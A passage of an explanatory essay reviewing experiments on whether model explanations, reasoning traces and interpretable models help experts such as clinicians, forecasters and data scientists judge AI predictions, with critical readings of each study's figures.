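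Warning about unusual cases is practical for experts too, since the warning takes only one line. It resembles the FDA's request that software tell doctors about missing or unexpected inputs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases. They also suggest hiding a model's internals until somebody asks for them, and later designs have developed this idea into layered displays.

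### Making one's own estimate first

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, showing people the model's weights did almost no harm. Pricing a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment unaided may have made them notice what was wrong with it.

This comparison is between experiments that also differed in other ways. People practised on three apartments instead of ten, and their own first estimate stayed on the screen, where it could anchor them in the right direction. A hospital that had doctors record a diagnosis before seeing a model's advice would get both effects, so in practice it may not matter which one helped.

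In a pilot for this experiment, participants made a first estimate, saw the prediction and then moved on to the next apartment. Those with the two-input formula soon began to give first estimates close to predictions they hadn't yet seen, presumably because they had learned the weights. Similarly, a doctor who knows a simple risk score by heart could give a first estimate that looks independent but is already partly based on the model's answer.

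Some evidence from experts also favours keeping human and AI judgements apart. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data from Chanda and colleagues' melanoma study, in which explanations had brought no clear gain. Collecting the two judgements independently and then combining them raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

The weights did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues design the unusual apartments. The researchers could see that the model put a very high value on bathrooms, so they knew what kind of apartment it would misprice. But they had plenty of time to study the formula and didn't have to price an apartment while doing so. The forecasters who wanted to learn how a model worked before the season, rather than during a storm, were asking for similar conditions.

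### Four levels of explanation for clinicians

A radiologist might cope better with extra detail than a layperson would, because she knows what a tumour looks like, while a layperson may not know what a third bathroom is worth. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025), in *The impact of AI explanations on clinicians’ trust and diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 28 clinicians in the United States, including 17 radiologists and 5 oncologists.

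The clinicians classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images alone, then ten at each of four levels of explanation, which always came in the same order. The AI, a convolutional neural network, was right about 81% of the time.

| Level | What the screen showed | Accuracy | Understandability (five-point scale) | Trust (five-point scale) | Time per image, compared with level 1 |
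|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI's diagnosis | 73.6% | 3.18 | 3.03 | – |
| 2 | Also the probability of each diagnosis | 74.1% | 2.89 | 2.98 | +21% |
| 3 | Also the estimated location of the tumour | 66.3% | 3.07 | 3.09 | +3% |
| 4 | Also which parts of that location were more and less certain | 66.8% | 2.71 | 2.89 | +55% |

Accuracy at levels 3 and 4 was about 7 percentage points lower than at level 1, and chance would rarely produce drops of that size. At level 4 the clinicians also found the AI harder to understand and took longer over each image. The other differences in the table, including all those in trust, could be due to chance. All four levels were better than working without the AI.

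The design of Rezaeian and colleagues' study leaves room for doubt about their conclusion that the simplest of the four displays was best. Everyone saw the levels in the same order, so the clinicians were more tired by levels 3 and 4, and the effect of the explanations can't be separated from the effect of the order. A loss of 7 points is also less than one image in a set of ten. If the later sets contained harder images, or images on which the AI made one more mistake, accuracy could have fallen even without explanations.

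Practice would normally counteract the effect of fatigue on speed, so the extra time clinicians took at level 4 is a little more convincing. They had to interpret a new kind of picture at that level, which plausibly took a while.

The way the study recorded answers adds another uncertainty. Clinicians rated how far they agreed with the AI, and typed in their own diagnosis only if they disagreed. A rating above neutral counted as accepting the AI's answer, even if the clinician had some reservations. The results don't separate right advice from wrong, so the fall in accuracy could mean that clinicians rejected more good advice, accepted more bad advice, or both, and these failures call for different remedies.

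The same clinicians also rated their mental effort and stress. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report that mental demand did not rise with the level of explanation. It was slightly lower at levels 2, 3 and 4 than at level 1, but the differences could be due to chance. In their discussion, they write that level 4 increased mental demand, which contradicts their results. Stress did rise at level 3, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale.

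So if these clinicians were overloaded, they didn't feel it as effort. They may have missed things without noticing, as the doctor with the sepsis alarm might. But the tumour outline could also have misled them by being in the wrong place, and then the problem would be its accuracy rather than the amount of detail. In the chest X-ray study from the previous section, radiologists who received explanations raised fewer false alarms, so showing experts more about an image doesn't always make their decisions worse.

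Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan also conclude that high confidence scores led to over-reliance. Their figures are hard to accept as they stand, because they report a 1.5-point drop in accuracy as statistically significant but an 8.7-point drop as not significant.

The study has a more basic limit as evidence of how much technical detail experts need. Levels 2 to 4 added facts about the image on the screen, but none described the neural network, its training or its known failures, so the results are not direct evidence of what including those details would do.

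### Adding a description of the algorithm

Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) did vary how much people learned about the technique, in an experiment with 103 students in an online course. The students graded one another's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh or careless graders.

The idea came from a real class where some teaching assistants had marked homework more strictly than others. Students calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, then became upset again when they saw the original and corrected grades side by side.

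Kizilcec showed one group of online students only their final grade. A second group also read a short explanation of how their peers' grades had been adjusted, which mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". A third group saw all of this plus the raw grades from their peers and the adjustments to them. All three groups answered questions about how fair and accurate the system was, how well they understood it and how much they trusted their peers. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

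| What students saw | Trust when the grade was well below their own estimate | Trust when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Also how the algorithm adjusts grades | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Also the raw grades and the adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Students with disappointing grades had much lower trust in the first and third groups, but not in the second. Kizilcec suggests that a moderate amount of information is best, and that the raw grades either confused students or drew their attention back to the bad result. Students in the third group did rate their own understanding lower than those in the second.

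The groups were small, with 103 people spread over six cells of the table. Trust is also the wrong measure of whether the third group had too much information, because a student who learns that the algorithm lowered her grade may have a good reason to trust it less. The second group couldn't check anything. Its members read that the method corrected for harsh graders, in language that few of them could probably have explained, and the disappointed ones were as trusting as everyone else. A developer who wanted to calm unhappy users would choose the second version, but it is unknown whether that version helped anyone judge the grades better.

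### How hard experts work, and where they look

Newer studies with professionals measure effort and attention more closely, but they mostly vary the form of an explanation or whether one is given, rather than its amount. They had little earlier research to build on. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) cites only one study in which the size of an explanation affected cognitive load and another in which its structure did.

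An explanation's format can change how much effort a decision takes without changing how accurate it is. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung diseases with a conversational AI that presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flow chart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors reported the lowest load with the decision tree, took the longest with the flow chart, and trusted the highlighted text most. Their accuracy was about the same with all four.

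Doctors were right 97.5% of the time when the AI was reliable and 95.5% when it was less reliable, so there was almost no room for a better or worse explanation to make a visible difference. They also had up to 90 seconds with each patient's records before the AI's advice appeared, so they may have already settled on a diagnosis. Hospitals may still care about the time and effort.

A detailed tool can reduce effort if it replaces other work. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an interpretable AI tool with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. Their average workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, was about 6 points lower with the tool than without it. The reduction was clearest among the seven junior clinicians, while some senior ones criticised the screen as too dense. Because the study compared the tool with no AI,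 the reduction may have come from the prediction or from not having to gather the patient's data by hand.

Some experts prefer more detail than the shortest version gives. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), six of eight professional sleep scorers, who mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings, preferred a medium level of detail, and the other two preferred the most detailed version. Like the forecasters' ratings, these preferences don't show which version led to better work.

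Eye tracking more directly tests the idea that explanations compete with the case for attention. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, recorded where nurses and shift planners looked while they used a program that suggests changes to a hospital ward's rota. Each suggestion could come with a short reason, such as a reduction in overstaffing. When the reasons were shown, people looked more at them and less at the shift plan.

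Most participants liked the explanations, but three complained of too much information. The explanations didn't significantly change how often people accepted a suggestion or how confident they were in their decisions. Even a few words of explanation can lead an expert to look less at the case itself, but these results don't show that this makes decisions worse. For example, a planner who reads that a shift has too many staff may no longer need to count the names.

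The program's forecasts caused more trouble. Participants often misread the forecasts' 95% prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the true value 95 times in 100, and became less confident in their decisions. In principle, planners need this extra detail to judge how far to trust a forecast.

The dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* also had more to look at when the AI gave explanations, and they became more accurate. When they agreed with the AI, their eyes came to rest on the screen an average of 16.7 times per image with explanations and 14.2 times without. When they disagreed, the averages were 22.7 and 19.6. The increase may reflect the extra material on the screen rather than strain. The gain in accuracy was modest, about 0.29 standard deviations, and 20 of the 76 dermatologists did worse with explanations.

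This study and Chanda and colleagues' earlier one used similar systems, but only the later one found a clear benefit, possibly because its system showed only the sign of melanoma it was most confident about. The earlier system listed every sign it had detected, including doubtful ones. A shorter list is easier to read and more likely to be right. But the later system was also more accurate, and its users answered fewer questions about each image. They also saw every image twice, first with the plain diagnosis and then with the explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

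## How explanations create unearned confidence

A short, readable explanation can still do harm. In Kizilcec's experiment, students with disappointing grades stayed as trusting as everyone else after reading a sentence about an "expectation maximization algorithm", although few could have said what that was. The sentence gave them no good reason for their confidence.

People can become overconfident because they may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent, or think they understand the model better than they do. Technical training can also lead them to trust whatever looks technical. Knowing about weather or medicine might protect an expert user against some of these mistakes but not others.

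### Explanations as a sign of competence

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (July 2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani tested how people react to a model that predicts whether American law graduates will pass the bar exam, which they need to practise law. The model predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass, and it ignores grades and class rank.

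The researchers built this model on purpose, using records of 20,000 candidates who took the exam in the 1990s. Most of the candidates passed, so the model is right 93.7% of the time, but a model that predicted a pass for everybody would be right 94.8% of the time.

"Trust junk" is material that makes a model look trustworthy but has no meaningful connection to how the model works. To measure its effect, researchers showed profiles of eight candidates to 83 people recruited online and asked them to predict who would pass. All the information shown was true. One group saw each profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw the model's accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates.

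People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also over-relied on it more, on 89.3% of errors compared with 75.3%. They averaged 25.3 points on a trust questionnaire, compared with 16.8 in the group that saw the least. Of the 28 participants in the group that saw the least, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. No participant worked out exactly what the model was doing.

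Some of this material was misleading. The display showed similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid the fact that the model predicted every Black man would fail. It also included every fact in the training data, as if the model used them all. So the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of material from the effect of how the researchers selected it.

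These participants were laypeople, but one, a law student, did call the model unfair. The student objected that someone near the bottom of the class at a low-ranked school can still pass. That would be a sensible criticism of a model that used schools and class rank, but this model did not use them. The student was suspicious because of what they knew about the subject, but they did not find the actual fault.

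Such knowledge could help more with the accuracy figure. A law professor who knew that about 95% of these candidates passed would see at once that 93.7% accuracy was unimpressive. But a list of the model's two inputs would have exposed the model's weakness to anyone, expert or not.

### Empty explanations

A reason can persuade people even when it contains no information. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first so she could copy five pages. 60% agreed when she gave no reason, 94% when she said she was in a rush, and 93% when she said it was because she had to make copies, which told them nothing new.

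*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to a diet app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real explanations, which described the calculations and how certain each recommendation was.

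| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad the app recommended for lunch | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With only ten people in a group, these figures are suggestive at best. One of the supposedly empty explanations also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and people may have chosen the salad because they believed it. Still, a background in IT clearly didn't make these participants immune to the empty explanations, which contained no technical detail to misunderstand.

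Eiband and colleagues point out that comparing a real explanation with no explanation doesn't show whether the explanation's content had any effect, because an empty explanation might have worked just as well. Most of the experiments with clinicians described earlier made this comparison. When a heatmap or SHAP chart raised doctors' trust, some of the increase may have come from having any chart at all.

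The effect doesn't always appear. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some received AI predictions with bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the AI worked. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, and if anything the bogus explanations made them less inclined to follow the AI. People who already have an opinion about a song may be harder to sway than people planning somebody else's diet.

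A poor explanation can also make a good model look bad. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people in an image classification task significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had observed while using it. They seem to have judged the model by the quality of its explanations.

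Experts know what a sensible reason in their field looks like, which should make them harder to fool with nonsense but can also mislead them. The intensive-care doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' study complained when the inputs listed as important seemed physiologically implausible. But a cardiologist may trust a model because its explanation ranks a familiar blood marker as the most important input, and if a model has found a real but unfamiliar pattern, its explanations will look wrong to her.

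### The illusion of explanatory depth

In the diet app experiment, more people felt they understood the algorithm after an empty explanation than after a real one. The difference was only two people, but the feeling of understanding is known to be unreliable in other settings too.

Psychologists call one form of this mistake the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002 in experiments with everyday things such as zippers and can openers. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items on a seven-point scale. For four of them, they then wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. People overestimated their knowledge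 of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of somebody who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but probably wants to know how to connect it to their phone. An explanation of short-range radio waves would not help them.

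A forecaster who has used the hail model all summer could make the same mistake. She knows where to find its maps and roughly when they run too high, and this may feel like knowing how the model weighs updrafts against humidity. The difference wouldn't matter on most days, but on an unusual day she might trust a high probability because of a factor she only imagined the model used.

Expertise doesn't remove the illusion. Researchers have reported it in expert adults as well as novices, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010), a review of how laypeople understand the world, cites recent views that formal scientists "may not be so different". Forecasters and doctors are also experts on storms and patients, not neural networks, so with a neural network they are in much the same position as a layperson with a zipper.

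The source of an explanation may add to unearned confidence. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people who believe in a source's authority may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one, and that easy access to answers from AI will strengthen this illusion. The essay offers an argument rather than experimental evidence, but a summary of a model's technique on official letterhead seems likely to have this effect.

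Instructors could also turn Rozenblit and Keil's method into an easy training exercise by asking forecasters to write down, step by step, how the hail model gets from its inputs to a probability. Many would probably discover that they couldn't. The original experiments show only that such an exercise lowers people's opinion of their own understanding, so somebody would still have to test whether it improves forecasters' decisions.

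### Reading things into an explanation

People can also understand an explanation correctly and then draw conclusions from it that don't follow. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation for models that estimated a person's risk of a disease:

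- a chart of how important each input was to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction changed with two of the inputs
- a counterfactual, which gave changes to the inputs that would alter the result
- the structure of the whole model

For each explanation, participants judged two statements. The explanation showed whether one was true or false but didn't contain enough information to settle the other, so the correct answer there was "cannot infer". For example, the importance chart for a diabetes model showed how much the model used glucose, insulin and body mass index. One statement was that raising a person's insulin and body mass index would raise the predicted risk. The chart didn't show this, because an important input can push a prediction either up or down.

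Participants did fairly well on the first kind of statement when the explanation was easy to read. They were right 85% of the time with the map and 68% with the importance chart, but only 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the full structure. They did much worse on the second kind, scoring 39% with the counterfactual and roughly 20% to 30% (inferred from the published statistics) with the other three. Guessing among the three possible answers would have scored about 33%.

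The two easiest formats to understand were therefore among the easiest to over-interpret. This pattern rests on only four formats, each with its own pair of statements, so some of it may reflect how tempting the particular statements were. More worryingly, with the importance chart and the full model structure, people who wrongly thought they could judge the second statement were more confident than people who correctly said they couldn't. People who understood more of what the explanations showed were no better at noticing what was missing.

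A background in science or engineering helped participants understand what the explanations showed, but didn't clearly help them recognise the gaps. General education helped slightly with both. Only seven of the 200 participants claimed even moderate knowledge of machine learning, so the study can't show what effect thorough training would have.

Doctors might find this mistake harder to avoid than laypeople do. A doctor knows that a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, so she would read that direction into the chart. She could be wrong about the model, which may have learned something odd from its training data. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limitations. An importance chart could include the note "This chart does not show whether an input raises or lowers the risk."

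### When technical training misleads

Data scientists should do much better than doctors and forecasters if the trouble were simply a lack of knowledge about machine learning. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some had SHAP charts, and the others had charts from a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input.

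The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For one, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as careless software might when filling in missing values. The charts then showed a jump in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 data scientists expressed suspicion. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools because of the tools' popularity. One admitted not fully understanding what SHAP values were but assumed there was a reason for showing them.

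Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. This made people less confident in the model, but it didn't clearly reduce their confidence in the charts or their willingness to put the model into use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as more ready for use than not.

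Few participants could read the charts properly. Only 5.6% accurately described what the score on a chart for a single prediction meant, and more than half didn't understand it at all. Participants who saw the additive model's charts read them more accurately and with less effort than those who saw SHAP's.

People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model into use. However, experience had only a weak negative correlation with confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27). One participant with four years' experience found no "red flags" in the rearranged charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the jump in income in the late thirties.

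These participants knew the technique but not the subject, the reverse of a forecaster's position. A labour economist with no interest in SHAP might have questioned the jump at 38 immediately. A later paper, Kaur et al. (2024), cites several other studies in which practitioners and laypeople misused such tools and trusted them too much. If years of practice often fail to prepare data scientists to read SHAP charts critically, a short course in machine learning seems unlikely to prepare a doctor.

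Technical training can also lead people to prefer explanations that look technical. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 undergraduates on an AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots behaved identically and differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced each move, and one displayed a column of unlabelled numbers.

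The numbers were the program's actual estimates of how much future reward each possible move would bring, and the robot always chose the move with the highest estimate. But the researchers told nobody this, and the numbers don't show why one move is better than another.

The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. They said the mathematics showed a method behind its behaviour, and that they could use the numbers to find faults. The online workers had no clear preference between the robots on intelligence, although they preferred the announcing robot on everything else. Some admired the numbers because they were incomprehensible. One wrote: "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

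Ehsan and colleagues call this faith in numbers unwarranted, which seems a little harsh on the students. A few worked out that the highest number determined the move, and an engineer could learn something from such a display. Most, though, credited the robot for information they couldn't yet use. The study collected only rankings and written reasons for them, so it doesn't show that the students would have followed bad advice. Undergraduates with one AI course are hardly experts, although they may resemble a forecaster who has taken one such course.

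Such a course can also be useful. The fog forecaster who had studied machine learning asked an excellent question, which was whether the training data included enough extreme events. This forecaster may have been using technical knowledge to think of ways the model could fail, whereas many of the students expected the robot to succeed because of how technical things looked.

### Reasons written by language models

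Both groups in the robot experiment gave their highest overall rankings to the robot with explanations in ordinary language. Those explanations were arguably the least faithful of the three, because a separate program wrote them by imitating what a person might say while making the same moves. Large language models such as ChatGPT can now produce this kind of explanation for almost any answer.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested whether such reasons help people recognise wrong answers. The 125 participants, all high-school graduates, judged a language model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers wanted people who could follow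 an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves.

One group of 25 saw only the answers. A second group also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes before it answers), and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth read an argument for the answer that a different language model had written afterwards. The last group read arguments for and against the answer. The table's final column gives the acceptance gap.

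| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. Every kind of explanation improved this ability, and the trace improved it as much as the two-sided arguments did. Among the answers people accepted, the share that was wrong was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%.

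Each percentage in the table also rests on only about 100 judgements, so differences of ten points could easily be due to chance. The two-sided version still looks promising, because people who read it accepted the fewest wrong answers. The one-sided argument looks the riskiest, since it was the only format with which people accepted more wrong answers than with no explanation.

Participants were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although that AI hadn't written the argument. They said the same of the reasoning trace in only 56.5% of cases. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but the share they judged correctly was lower when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). A confusing trace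 may have been a sign that the model was struggling, and people seem to have been right to treat it as one.

### Whether the written reasons are faithful

Even a reasoning trace may not describe how a model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite several studies which found that language models' explanations don't always include what influenced their answers, and others which found that whether a trace was correct was only loosely related to whether the answer was. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary instead of the full trace, and summarizing can introduce further discrepancies. Readers can't easily detect these problems. In another experiment cited by Palod and colleagues, people who saw one response at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones.

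In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue more generally against explanations that a second model or method adds afterwards. They reason that if such an explanation matched the original model completely, people could use it in place of the model, which would no longer be a black box. So either the explanation differs from the model, or nobody knows how well it matches. They would rather have qualified experts verify the predictions directly. These explanations do leave things out, but an incomplete explanation can still be accurate about what it covers, as the SHAP shares for the bleeding model are.

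A faithful explanation is not enough to justify confidence in a model's answer, because it may describe a bad calculation. Readers can still benefit from an unfaithful explanation if they treat it as an argument and check it. Suppose a language model writes that a mole is probably a melanoma because its border is irregular. A dermatologist can examine the border, and her findings are evidence about the mole even if the border had nothing to do with the model's answer.

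Expertise has the best chance of protecting people here, but there is little direct evidence that it does. In Xu and colleagues' study, fluent written reasons for wrong diagnoses misled laypeople but hardly lowered the accuracy of primary care physicians. But the physicians' accuracy was already so low that we can infer little from this about how a dermatologist would fare.

The exam experiment offers weak evidence about people who know the subject. When participants said they knew the answer to a problem immediately, they judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation and 61.5% with arguments for and against it. When they thought they might solve the problem given more time, the pattern reversed, and they were correct 47.4% of the time with no explanation and 64.0% with both sides. Few participants could have known many of these answers, so the first pair of figures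 is especially uncertain. The drop in that pair may be simply because people who already know the answer have nothing to gain from a well-written case against it.

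## Whether seeing the internals helps experts catch a faulty model

The best argument for technical detail comes from a pneumonia model whose most dangerous fault did not show in its test results. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project in the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients.

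Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each input a single weight. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

Another program in the project learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the doctors about this at the next project meeting, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's account. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at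 once, often directly to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other patients.

The rule correctly predicts outcomes for patients who receive that care, but using it to decide who needs the care could kill people, because it would count asthma as a reason to send a patient home. Testing the model on held-back patients would not reveal the problem. Those patients received the same care, so a model that has learned the rule scores slightly better than one that hasn't.

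The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma input, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned to predict a lower risk for them. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

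The researchers could have found this fault without looking inside a network, by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the predictions. They could have tested every other input the same way. But a dangerous pattern may appear only when several inputs combine, and there are far too many combinations to try. A readable model at least gives doctors a finite list of things to check.

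### One curve per input

Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the pneumonia patients with a generalised additive model. It works out a patient's risk score by addition:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₄₆(last input)

Each f is a curve that the computer learns from the data. A doctor can see it as a chart, with the input's value along the bottom and the amount it adds to the score up the side. The score converts to a probability:

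probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

The baseline score is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. For an 86-year-old patient with a temperature above 41.5°C, the age curve adds 0.35 and the temperature curve adds at least 1. If the other inputs cancel out, the score is at least −0.85 and the risk is at least about 30%. A doctor could check this with a calculator. The model makes its prediction by adding these amounts, so they are faithful by construction, whereas SHAP works out each input's share after the model has made its prediction.

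Separate curves can't show an effect that depends on two inputs together, such as the extra risk when a patient with low haemoglobin also faces a long operation. Caruana and colleagues therefore added 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs and displayed each one as a coloured grid. One grid shows that cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients.

| Method | AUC on the pneumonia data |
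|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.858 |

The readable models were at least as accurate as the forests and boosted trees here, although all five scores are close together.

Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier or more intensive care. The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which led the researchers to discover that the data had no patients in that range because all normal heart rates had been recorded as zero.

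Researchers in the 1990s project had not noticed the lung disease and chest pain patterns, even though they used logistic regression, which shows a weight for every input. They had chosen that model because they could read it, but if its weights for those two conditions were also misleading, they missed the problem.

### What doctors changed

A doctor who recognises a bad curve can redraw it without retraining the model. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe software they built for doing this on screen. A physician on their team used it to examine a model of sepsis treatment in 26,564 children.

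The temperature curve had roughly the expected shape, with higher risk at both extremes. But it had a peak near 96°F that the physician couldn't explain, and a dip between 103 and 104°F. The dip might have arisen because doctors waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down before treating for sepsis. The team removed both. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the physician said. The team kept a sudden rise in risk at very high blood pressures, although those readings were probably errors, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis.

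The team also edited the pneumonia model. Its age curve fell sharply after 100, perhaps because the data included so few people that old. Raising that part of the curve to match slightly younger patients added two errors in a sample of 5,000, both false alarms. The team then set the effect of asthma to zero, a cautious change since doctors believe that asthma raises the risk.

These examples show that physicians can find and fix faults, but the physicians belonged to the research team, and the study did not test whether the edited models led to better care. The usual test scores can't show whether an edit was right, because removing the asthma effect should slightly lower the model's score on past patients, and so would removing a real pattern that happened to look strange. One data scientist who tried the software worried that people could "just add whatever relationship they want".

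Experts may also use their knowledge to explain away a fault. Seven data scientists looked at a loan model that gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying. Five thought this made sense because such people have little experience borrowing, but two of the five still raised the score.

Caruana and colleagues add that a curve shows only correlation. The age curve jumps at 67, possibly because people who retire change their habits or insurance, and again at 86, which may be an accident of the data. A doctor can see both jumps but can't tell from the chart which one is real.

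### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants developers to use readable models for all decisions that seriously affect people's lives. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that an explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, and Afroogh and colleagues later repeated this point. If the explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, a user can't tell whether a given case is among the other 10%.

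Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could see the formula would know to consider the charge separately, although a plain list of inputs would be enough for that. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries about each person. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin describes a model that is just as accurate but has only three short rules, based only on age and past crimes.

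Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones, as many developers believe, at least for tables of meaningful inputs such as blood values or past arrests. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team improved the predictions more by correcting errors in the data, which they could do because they understood the results. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats her proposal that people use an opaque model for such decisions only after proving that no readable model is similarly accurate.

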